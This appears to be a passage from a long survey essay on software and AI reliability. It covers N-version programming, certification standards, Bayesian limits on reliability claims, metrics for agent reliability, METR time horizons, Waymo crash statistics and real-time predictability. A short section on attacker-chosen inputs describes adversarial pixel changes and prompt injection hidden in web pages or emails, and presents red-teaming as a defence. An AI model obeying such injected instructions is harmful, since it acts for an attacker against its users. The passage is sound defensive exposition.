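Algirdas Avizienis, later the first author of the dependability taxonomy, and three of his former students strongly criticised the experiment. They argued that the programmers had worked casually and that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. In their own study of six versions, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that this was a count of faults rather than joint failures, so it did not test whether the versions failed independently.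 They also cited a NASA study in which one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part. Its twenty versions were written at four universities by methods close to those the critics favoured, and their failures were again not independent. This seems a good answer to the charge of casual programming.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if two of three versions fail but give different answers, the voter has no majority and doesn't act on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has failed if it produces no output when it should. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe state to stop in. Swedish railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed, so disagreement caused a delay rather than a collision, but an aircraft's flight controls must keep working during flight.

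Knight and Leveson also acknowledged that most of the programmers had little professional experience, that the versions had at most about 1,000 lines, and that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded only that nobody should assume versions fail independently, and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Independence would also be hard to prove for more reliable software. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million, a thousand times as often as independence predicts. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure.

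Cost was long a major obstacle to N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. Lower cost would not stop the versions from sharing mistakes, and versions written by one model might share more mistakes than those written by 27 students did.

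### What prior evidence can add

Assessors usually consider how a flight-control program's developers worked and how similar programs have performed, as well as its test hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much this other evidence could add. In Bayesian terms, an assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it as the test proceeds. If the assessor initially thinks all rates are equally likely and then sees t hours without a failure, the program's probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). For this assessor, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, but only a one in a million chance of lasting a billion more. An assessor who concludes from the same 1,000 hours that the program will probably last a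 million must have largely believed this before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini found the usual sources of support for such a belief too weak. Growth models, failure-free testing, redundancy and good engineering practice can each justify only a limited claim. Combining them justifies a stronger claim, but it often falls short of the most demanding requirements by several orders of magnitude. They have since denied setting a universal limit, though readers often credit them with one of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The reliability an assessor can claim depends on the system and the evidence about it.

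Reviews and mathematical proofs are mainly evidence that a program contains no relevant fault. If an assessor is justifiably 99 per cent sure of this, the program has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing, however long it runs, which can be very useful for equipment with a long service life. But this gives little information about the failure rate in the remaining 1 per cent of cases. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

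Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates the effect of such doubts with invented figures. Suppose that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, while the other 10 per cent have one in 100. Without further knowledge, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost entirely because the certification may have been wrong. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the risk falls to about one in 7 million, since a bad model would almost certainly have crashed by then. If the bad models crashed only once in 100,000 flights, we would learn very little from those 1,000 flights.

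Strigini also sees value in backup arguments, which would hold even if the main claim were wrong. An assessor who could be nearly sure that the accident rate was no worse than one in 10,000 flights would have much less reason to worry about the first flights. Certifiers who accept only the main claim have no formal use for such an argument, but regulators like to see one.

### What DO-178C and IEC 61508 require

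The main standards for critical software address the limit on testing by regulating how software is developed. DO-178C, the 2011 aviation standard, assigns no failure rate to software, on the grounds that existing methods of estimating one did not give enough confidence for this purpose. Instead, an assessment of the aircraft determines how serious a software failure could be, and this severity sets the software's level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).

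Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Developers must plan the work, trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, review the results and control every change. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program deploys a brake when the wheels are turning *and* the aircraft is on the ground, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two with only one of them true. Such tests show that the logic has been exercised, but they don't measure how often the program will fail.

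IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry more generally. It does set numerical targets. Engineers analyse the hazards, decide how much each safety function has to reduce the risk, and assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The targets differ between functions that act at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and those that act more often or continuously. The zero-failure formula gives the amount of testing needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a function is within the upper limit of each band:

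| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Failures per hour, frequent or continuous use | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 30 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 300 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 3,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 30,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

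Testing software in thirty thousand simulated emergencies may be feasible, but running it for 300 million hours usually is not. For random hardware failures, engineers calculate a rate and compare it with the target. For software, the standard lists development and testing techniques and states how strongly it recommends each one at each level. Developers must justify omitting a highly recommended technique. The standard includes guidance on statistical testing, and developers can argue from previous use, but a new program can reach SIL 4 without a measured failure rate.

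It is reasonable to ask for more care where failures would do more harm, but using the recommended techniques is weak evidence that software meets a target failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its recommendations showed about a system's dependability. They described DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, as demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting an insufficient method because nobody could prove that the probability had been achieved. Some people called this description a caricature. Both standards can be defended as ways of preventing faults, but a certificate of compliance does not measure reliability. Ashmore also warns that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is practical.

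### Service experience and the safety of airliners

Airliners are very safe, even though no test could have established this before they entered service. The sociologist John Downer argues in *The 'Aviation Paradox'* (2017) that the official reliability calculations for new airliners cannot work in principle. He says they appear to work because manufacturers change their designs slowly, similar aircraft have flown an enormous number of hours, and investigators study accidents so that engineers can correct the causes. Confidence in a new model thus comes mostly from its predecessors' safety record. Downer doubts that this carries over to nuclear reactors, which are fewer and more varied and have much less service experience.

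Certification practice fits Downer's account. Sifakis writes that the maker of a certified aircraft cannot modify it, and so stores enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production. This is slightly overstated, because manufacturers do make changes after certification, with the regulator's approval. Strigini's example also supports Downer, since a short period of safe flying increases confidence more than the original certificate did.

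Service experience also has limits. An aircraft type that flew 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure would support a claimed failure rate of about 3 in 100 million per hour, thirty times worse than the target. Reaching the target means pooling the records of many types, and somebody has to judge whether the types are similar enough. The Boeing 737 MAX belonged to a family that had flown since the 1960s, but it had new software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Downer can fairly say that the danger lay in the departure from the older design. But deciding whether a change is small enough for the old record to apply is itself a safety assessment, which engineers have to make before the changed aircraft carries passengers.

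Defenders of formal assessment have the better case here. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners think assigning probabilities to design faults is infeasible and invites self-delusion. Others justify certifying systems without such probabilities on the grounds that very low failure rates cannot feasibly be proved. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. A calculation showing only limited grounds for confidence in a new flight-control system is useful because a regulator can see from it how much depends on the first years of service. Downer's argument defeats the claim that a pre-service calculation can prove a rate of one failure in a billion hours, but it gives no reason to abandon such calculations.

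Service experience also helps less when the software keeps changing. Sifakis objects to Tesla updating its cars' software roughly every month, because the standards for critical systems require manufacturers to establish trustworthiness at design time. Each update may correct known faults, but it can also introduce new ones, which would not appear in earlier service records.

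## Reliability of machine learning systems

Developers usually describe a trained model by its accuracy, the share of test examples that it gets right. Calculating reliability from accuracy alone requires assuming that the test examples resemble the cases the model will face, and that one mistake makes another no more likely. Under these assumptions, if a lift's door camera classifies 99.9 per cent of doorways correctly and the doors close 500 times a day, the camera has a 61 per cent chance of getting through a day without a mistake, because 0.999^500 is about 0.61. But a child in a costume might cause a mistake every time the doors start to close.

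*Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2022) lists the two concepts as separate requirements and defines reliability in the classical way.

### From test accuracy to reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, explains why the classical definition does not yet apply to AI agents. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. A customer-service agent might change a booking correctly but skip the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. A test that checks only the final booking would count this as a success, even though someone who guessed a reference could change another customer's booking in the same way.

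A system can give false answers while running normally, as Air Canada's chatbot did when it told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. A 2024 ISO/IEC proposal would exclude factual correctness from a reliability assessment, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

The operational profile is also unknown. For a ticket machine, an engineer can count how many groups of each size buy tickets. An agent may meet any web page, tool or instruction, and nobody has listed them in advance. Even the door camera's reliability can change greatly from one building to another. If it misses 5 per cent of wheelchair users and 0.05 per cent of other people, and wheelchair users make up 1 per cent of the test pictures, its accuracy is 99.9 per cent. In a hospital where they make up 20 per cent of passengers, the same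 camera misses about one person in 100, ten times the rate in the test. An engineer who knew about this weakness could correct the estimate, but a learned model's weaknesses may not match any category that anyone recorded.

Finally, operating conditions change. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Defense Department, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) list changing input data and deteriorating sensors among the causes of drift, and add that a system that keeps learning also drifts internally. They propose making any declaration of assurance depend on continued monitoring and retesting. They also warn that testers may be unable to collect enough data to cover all foreseeable conditions, let alone unforeseeable ones.

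### Inputs that an attacker chooses

A failure probability is an average over the operational profile. This is a reasonable way to describe accidents, but a low failure probability does not mean that a system is safe from someone who looks for the inputs that cause failures and supplies only those.

The best-known attacks on machine learning systems target image classifiers. An attacker can change an image's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier gives it a different label. Random changes of the same size might almost never have this effect, so ordinary testing would not reveal the weakness, but an attacker with access to the model can calculate which pixels to change. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read while doing something else.

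An attacker can also keep trying, and an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of working at least once in 3,000. An input that defeats one copy of a model will often defeat the others.

Handling a million ordinary emails without a failure is weak evidence that a system will handle a malicious one correctly. Kapusta and colleagues call for red-teaming, in which testers play the part of the attacker. The resulting success rates are useful, but they cover only the attacks the testers tried with the time and skill they had. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks, so their results cover only natural variation and accidental faults.

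### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues offer a working set of twelve measures, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), in four dimensions that they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They do not try to estimate a classical probability of failure-free operation.

Consistency has four measures, all of which compare repeated runs of a task. Outcome consistency concerns whether the agent succeeds or fails each time. If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task, the score for that task is

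(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Two further measures compare the agent's actions. One looks at how often each type of action occurs, and the other at the order of the actions, by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The fourth measures variation in cost, time and similar resources.

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its original accuracy, capped at 1. If an agent's accuracy drops from 80 to 60 per cent when experimenters reword its instructions, its robustness to rewording is 0.75. The other two measures use the same ratio for faults, such as a tool that times out, and for changes in the environment, such as a database that changes its date format. A weak agent can score well, since one that completes a tenth of its tasks under both conditions scores 1.

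Predictability depends on the agent's stated confidence in its own work, which the experimenters request after each task. (People can also predict an agent's success from outside, without asking it.) The safety measures cover how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

The severity weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. The safety score can also hide one, since an agent that commits a severe violation in one task in 100 gets 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in four tasks in 100.

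### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of their tasks. One is steady and always fails the same tenth of tasks. The other is erratic and has a 10 per cent chance of failing each task on each attempt.

For the steady agent, p is either 0 or 1 on every task, so its outcome consistency is 1. For the erratic agent, p is 0.9 on every task, so its consistency is 0.8², or 0.64. If we run each task eight times, the steady agent succeeds all eight times on 90 per cent of the tasks, while the erratic agent does so on only about 43 per cent, because 0.9^8 is about 0.43.

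A company that processes refunds would probably prefer the steady agent, because the company could learn which requests to send to a person. But a programmer who can easily check each result and try again may well prefer the erratic agent, because at least one of its eight attempts at any task will almost certainly succeed, while the steady agent never completes the difficult tenth of its tasks.

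With only a few runs, p varies by chance, which raises the average consistency score. Over five runs, the erratic agent would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64. The score also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of it. An agent that fails at random scores 0.04 at 60 per cent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 per cent, and an agent that fails every task every time scores 1, the maximum.

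### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. For example, it completes about 80 per cent of the tasks on which it states 80 per cent confidence. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average of these gaps from 1.

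Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures. It is measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is usually the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this average from 1 so that higher is better.

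The following invented agents all complete 90 per cent of their tasks:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | 1 − Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 70% on successes, 60% on failures | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 100% on successes, 0% on failures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent in the top row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users find its failures. The agent in the middle row understates its abilities, but a user who checked every output with confidence below 65 per cent would catch every mistake. Its Brier score is still slightly worse than the first agent's. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score for the predictability dimension, so a buyer who wants to know which outputs to check should also look at discrimination.

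### What the experiments found

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web browsing, calculation or reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times under the original conditions. The researchers also tried five rewordings of every instruction, introduced tool faults with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed the format of tools and data.

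Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models. They tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order, and their use of resources varied considerably, especially on GAIA. This was so even though the researchers had set the models, where possible, to always choose the most probable next fragment of text.

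Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but some had more trouble with reworded instructions, particularly on GAIA. This is a little surprising, since a broken tool seems likely to do more harm than a different phrasing. One proposed explanation is that τ-bench leaves few valid ways to carry out an instruction, whereas a slight misreading on GAIA can lead the agent to run an entirely different search.

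Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models were particularly well calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. These newer models had become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at identifying the tasks they fail. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare.

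Benchmark quality also affected the scores. Calibration improved markedly when the researchers removed the 24 faulty airline tasks. An agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in calculating outcome consistency, so its figures are not comparable with those in the ICML version.

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what people ask agents to do, and a single airline task accounts for nearly 4 percentage points of accuracy on the airline tasks. The agents had one arrangement of tools and instructions per benchmark, and another might have produced different results. A language model judged the safety violations, and its own reliability is uncertain. Choosing the most probable text may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Above all, the tasks are not a sample of any customer's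 operational profile. The results can help a buyer compare agents, but not predict how often an agent will fail in the buyer's own office.

### Whether more capable agents will be reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still has to be measured separately from capability, because current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and researchers keep devising harder ones. They accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability with it, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and is perfectly calibrated if it always states full confidence.

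Greater capability can also make an agent more reliable well before it is perfect. If the erratic agent's success rate rose from 90 to 99 per cent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row would rise from 43 to 92 per cent without any work on consistency. However, a model's consistency score can fall as its capability improves. An older model that always fails a task scores 1 on it, while a newer one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary because they can solve a task in several ways. Part of the difference may be that larger models sometimes complete tasks that smaller ones always fail.

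I would still keep the separate measurements. The researchers' better argument is that two equally accurate agents can differ in how predictable their failures are, which accuracy does not measure. Their evidence that capability and reliability progress separately is weaker, because some of their measures depend on accuracy.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's success varies with the length of a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Researchers first find how long each task takes a skilled person, then run the agent on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve for its chance of success. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way.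 Both are in human working time, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in a few minutes.

In METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. For an employer who can tolerate one failure in five, it is therefore suited to tasks that take people about half an hour, not five hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons in earlier models. They also said that they had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at 95 per cent, which is a modest requirement for unattended work.

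### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a simple explanation for these curves. He assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its chance of success is then exp(−λt), the same formula as for hardware with a constant failure rate, except that t is the length of the task. The 50 per cent horizon is the agent's half-life, so the agent has a 25 per cent chance of completing a task twice that long.

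One way to justify the assumption is to model a long task as a series of subtasks that must all succeed, which gives the product law for parts in series. This model also suggests that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

If the failure rate is constant, the ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon is

ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, had an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough to what a constant failure rate predicts, given the noise. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is 0.09. A constant failure rate would predict an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, over three times the measured 27.

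Ord had presented the proposal as a starting point, and he abandoned it in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, meaning that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. For human testers it was about 0.37. A shape of 0.6 implies that the 80 per cent horizon is about 0.15 times the 50 per cent horizon, which would give Opus 4.5 an 80 per cent horizon of about 44 minutes. This is closer to the measured value but still too long, and Ord says that Opus 4.5's results puzzle him.

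The choice of curve matters much more when the required success rate is higher. For a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant failure rate gives a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes, and a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. METR's own curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50 per cent horizon. It fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but according to Ord it gives 99 per cent horizons about 20 times as long. As he concludes, nobody yet knows these horizons, although much useful work requires at least 99 per cent reliability.

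### Why the curves do not show when agents fail

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of this kind cannot show that the failure rate falls during a task. Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and this alone can produce such a curve. Ord had noticed this problem himself in a footnote.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 73 per cent on 15-minute tasks, 45 per cent on one-hour tasks and 25 per cent on four-hour tasks. If all the tasks had the same constant failure rate, the success rate would fall from 73 per cent at 15 minutes to 28 per cent at one hour and less than 1 per cent at four hours. The overall rate falls more slowly, even though the failure rate within each task is constant, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come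 from the easy ones.

Repeated runs can help check whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within every task, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task, however much the tasks vary in difficulty. If two successes are more likely, the failure rate rises during the task. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling failure rate. In the older data, pairs of runs from different sessions pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models. In the newer data, three of the five leading models with enough such pairs gave the same result, but none of the ten leading models did when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured with human testers rather than estimated.

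This analysis assumes that runs are independent and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Neither assumption can be verified from the data. The results could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it. Experimenters would have to test the same task at several lengths to decide between these explanations. Zhao's preprint therefore gives good reason to doubt that failure rates fall during a task, but much weaker reason to believe that they rise.

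In the repeated runs of METR's agents, success depends a good deal on the particular task, as with the steady agent. Zhao cites an analysis in which an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if runs had been independent. This is compatible with the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found, since METR's tasks range in length from seconds to many hours and include many that a given model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

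### Longer tasks and real work

Time horizons are also an uneven unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Estimates of 80 per cent horizons in this range are also rather fragile, because success hardly varies with task length and a small error in the success rate can therefore move the horizon a long way.

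The leading models have also become too capable for existing tasks to measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's next major update came in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where the work requires judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which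 METR's staff judged useful.

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, and so overstate the length of task that AI can manage in real research. He cites figures from OpenAI's internal use, in which the 80 per cent time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This is a fair objection to using a time horizon to forecast reliability at work, because METR's tasks are not a sample of any workplace's operational profile. An employer would need results from its own tasks.

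### Automated driving

Reliability claims are easier to test for automated driving than for AI agents that do many kinds of tasks. A developer can limit its cars to certain streets, speeds and weather, which engineers call the operational design domain. A crash is a fairly clear failure, and miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. An agent that both books flights and edits programs has no equivalent unit of exposure.

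Rare failures take a long time to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation noted that American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so showing that the injury rate was no higher would take only about 4 million miles without an injury.

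The calculation was for a test fleet, but companies have since accumulated miles by carrying passengers. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driving with human driving in the same areas. They reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In a 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had nine insurance claims for property damage and two for injury over 25.3 million miles. The researchers expected human drivers to have 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance.

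Waymo's employees took part in both studies, so independent replication would be valuable. The human figures are harder to establish than the company's own. People don't report many minor crashes to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, although this matters less for serious injuries. Insurance claims avoid that problem but count only crashes for which somebody claims against the insured driver. The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, and a sober driver in a new car is a harder standard to beat.

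These comparisons are fairly strong evidence about injuries on the roads where the cars drove, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo has reported similar results for 127 million miles up to September 2025. Even with no deaths, a record of that length would show only that the death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human average that Kalra and Paddock used. The cars also used several versions of the software over those miles, and a good record in Phoenix is little evidence of how well they would drive in snow.

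## Predictability of conventional automation

Predictability is the extent to which a given observer can anticipate a system's behaviour or the quality of its results. A driverless taxi with an excellent safety record can still be unpredictable to the motorist behind it if it stops for no visible reason. Engineers wanted predictability from machines long before machines learned from data, but they used the word for at least four different properties.

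A lift is deterministic if the same state and input always produce the same output. For example, whenever the car is idle on the second floor and somebody calls from the fifth, it goes up. Its timing is predictable if an engineer can say how long a response may take, such as at most half a second between a hand crossing the light beam and the doors reversing. People also call a lift predictable if it follows its specification, for example by never moving with its doors open, or if a passenger can tell what it will do next.

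A lift can have the other three properties and still confuse its passengers. Suppose it returns to the ground floor at 8.40 every morning, ready for the office rush. Someone waiting on the third floor sees an empty car go past, even though the controller is working as intended.

### Determinism and chance

The "state" in the definition includes everything the machine remembers. Two identical presses of a lamp's on/off button have opposite effects, but the button is still deterministic because each result depends on whether the lamp was already on. Determinism helps engineers find faults because they can reproduce a failure by repeating the same inputs from the same state.

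A deterministic process can still be impossible to forecast for long. Take a number x between 0 and 1, and repeatedly replace it using the rule

x → 4x(1 − x)

Nothing in the rule is random, and anyone can follow it with a calculator. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. Now suppose that the true starting value is 0.300001, but an instrument reads it as 0.3:

| Steps | Forecast, starting from 0.300000 | Actual value, starting from 0.300001 |
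|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The forecast is accurate for ten steps and useless after twenty. The error roughly doubles at each step on average, so an instrument a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about ten steps. Mathematicians call this behaviour chaotic. In *Unpredictable Outcome in Unstructured Environments*, a set of slides from Australia's defence science organisation, Reid (2016) lists other deterministic systems that are strongly unpredictable and warns that they can look regular for deceptively long stretches. Someone who knew the starting value exactly could calculate every later value, which is one reason formal definitions of predictability specify a predictor.

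Random devices can be predictable in the respects that matter to their owners. An airport gate might select each passenger for a search with a probability of one in ten, independently of the others. Neither the staff nor a smuggler can predict who will be searched next. But if 10,000 passengers come through each day, the daily number of searches has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 30. On about 95 per cent of days it will be between 940 and 1,060, a range narrow enough for the manager to decide how many searchers to employ.

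The gate could instead choose one passenger at random from each successive group of ten. This would fix the daily total at 1,000, but it would also make individual choices more predictable, because a smuggler who saw an early search in one group would know that no one else in that group would be searched.

Real-Time's *Probability Metrics and Determinism*, a page on a real-time computing website, defines predictability as the degree to which something can be known in advance. Measuring it therefore requires a model that produces forecasts and a metric for how good they are. For the airport gate, the model is the probability of selection, and the metric might be the width of the range that contains the total on 95% of days. The page says that practitioners and researchers in the field nearly always confuse predictability with determinism.

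### Worst-case execution time

In real-time computing, an answer can be correct and still fail because it comes too late. An airbag controller that detects a crash a second after the impact is useless. Engineers therefore try to determine the worst-case execution time of a piece of code, which is the longest the code can take to run on particular hardware, for any input and any initial hardware state.

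Analysts usually calculate an upper bound on the code's running time, because even the slowest of many test runs may not meet the worst combination of input and hardware state. They trace the possible paths through the code, work out the most times each loop can repeat, add up the slowest possible times for the instructions on each path, and take the longest total. They cannot calculate a bound if there is any loop whose repetitions they cannot limit.

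The processor matters as much as the code. Suppose that a task has to read 1,000 values from memory, that the reads take up nearly all its time, and that it has to finish within 15 microseconds. A simple processor takes 10 nanoseconds for every read, so the task always takes 10 microseconds. Another processor has a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. It takes 2 nanoseconds to read a value that is in the cache, but 30 to fetch one that is not. If the cache holds the value 95 per cent of the time, the average read takes

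0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 nanoseconds

The processor with the cache therefore finishes in 3.4 microseconds on average, nearly three times as fast as the simple one. But if the analyst cannot rule out a slow fetch on any of the 1,000 reads, the worst-case bound for the processor with the cache is 30 microseconds, three times as long as the simple processor takes, so only the simple processor is guaranteed to meet the deadline.

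A better analysis can change this result even if the machine stays the same. If the analyst proves that the cache must hold the value for at least 600 of the reads, the bound falls to 600 × 2 + 400 × 30 nanoseconds, or 13.2 microseconds, and the faster processor qualifies. Timing predictability therefore depends on what analysts can prove about the hardware as well as on the hardware itself.

The embedded-systems engineer Jack Ganssle makes the same complaint about caches and other features that speed up processors but make execution times uncertain. He also points to interrupts, which make the processor pause its current task to handle something else. When the task resumes, some of its data may no longer be in the cache, so the processor has to fetch it again. Ganssle warns that a system running close to its limits can suddenly start missing deadlines.

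A task's response time can be much longer than its execution time if more urgent tasks interrupt it. Suppose that a task needs at most 10 milliseconds of processing, and that a more urgent task runs for 3 milliseconds every 10 milliseconds. In the worst case, both become ready at the same time. The urgent task runs for 3 milliseconds, the less urgent task runs for 7, the urgent task interrupts for another 3, and the less urgent task then completes its last 3. The less urgent task therefore takes 16 milliseconds to respond, and testing it by itself would underestimate its worst-case response time.

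How much of this an engineer can guarantee depends on whether the workload is fixed. *What is predictability for real-time systems?* distinguishes between static and dynamic systems. In a static system, engineers may be able to show, without using probabilities, that every task will meet its deadline for the system's whole life. In a dynamic system, the article calls for a complete guarantee only for critical tasks. For the rest, it calls for engineers to assess performance statistically over various periods and to estimate how particular tasks will perform given the system's current state.

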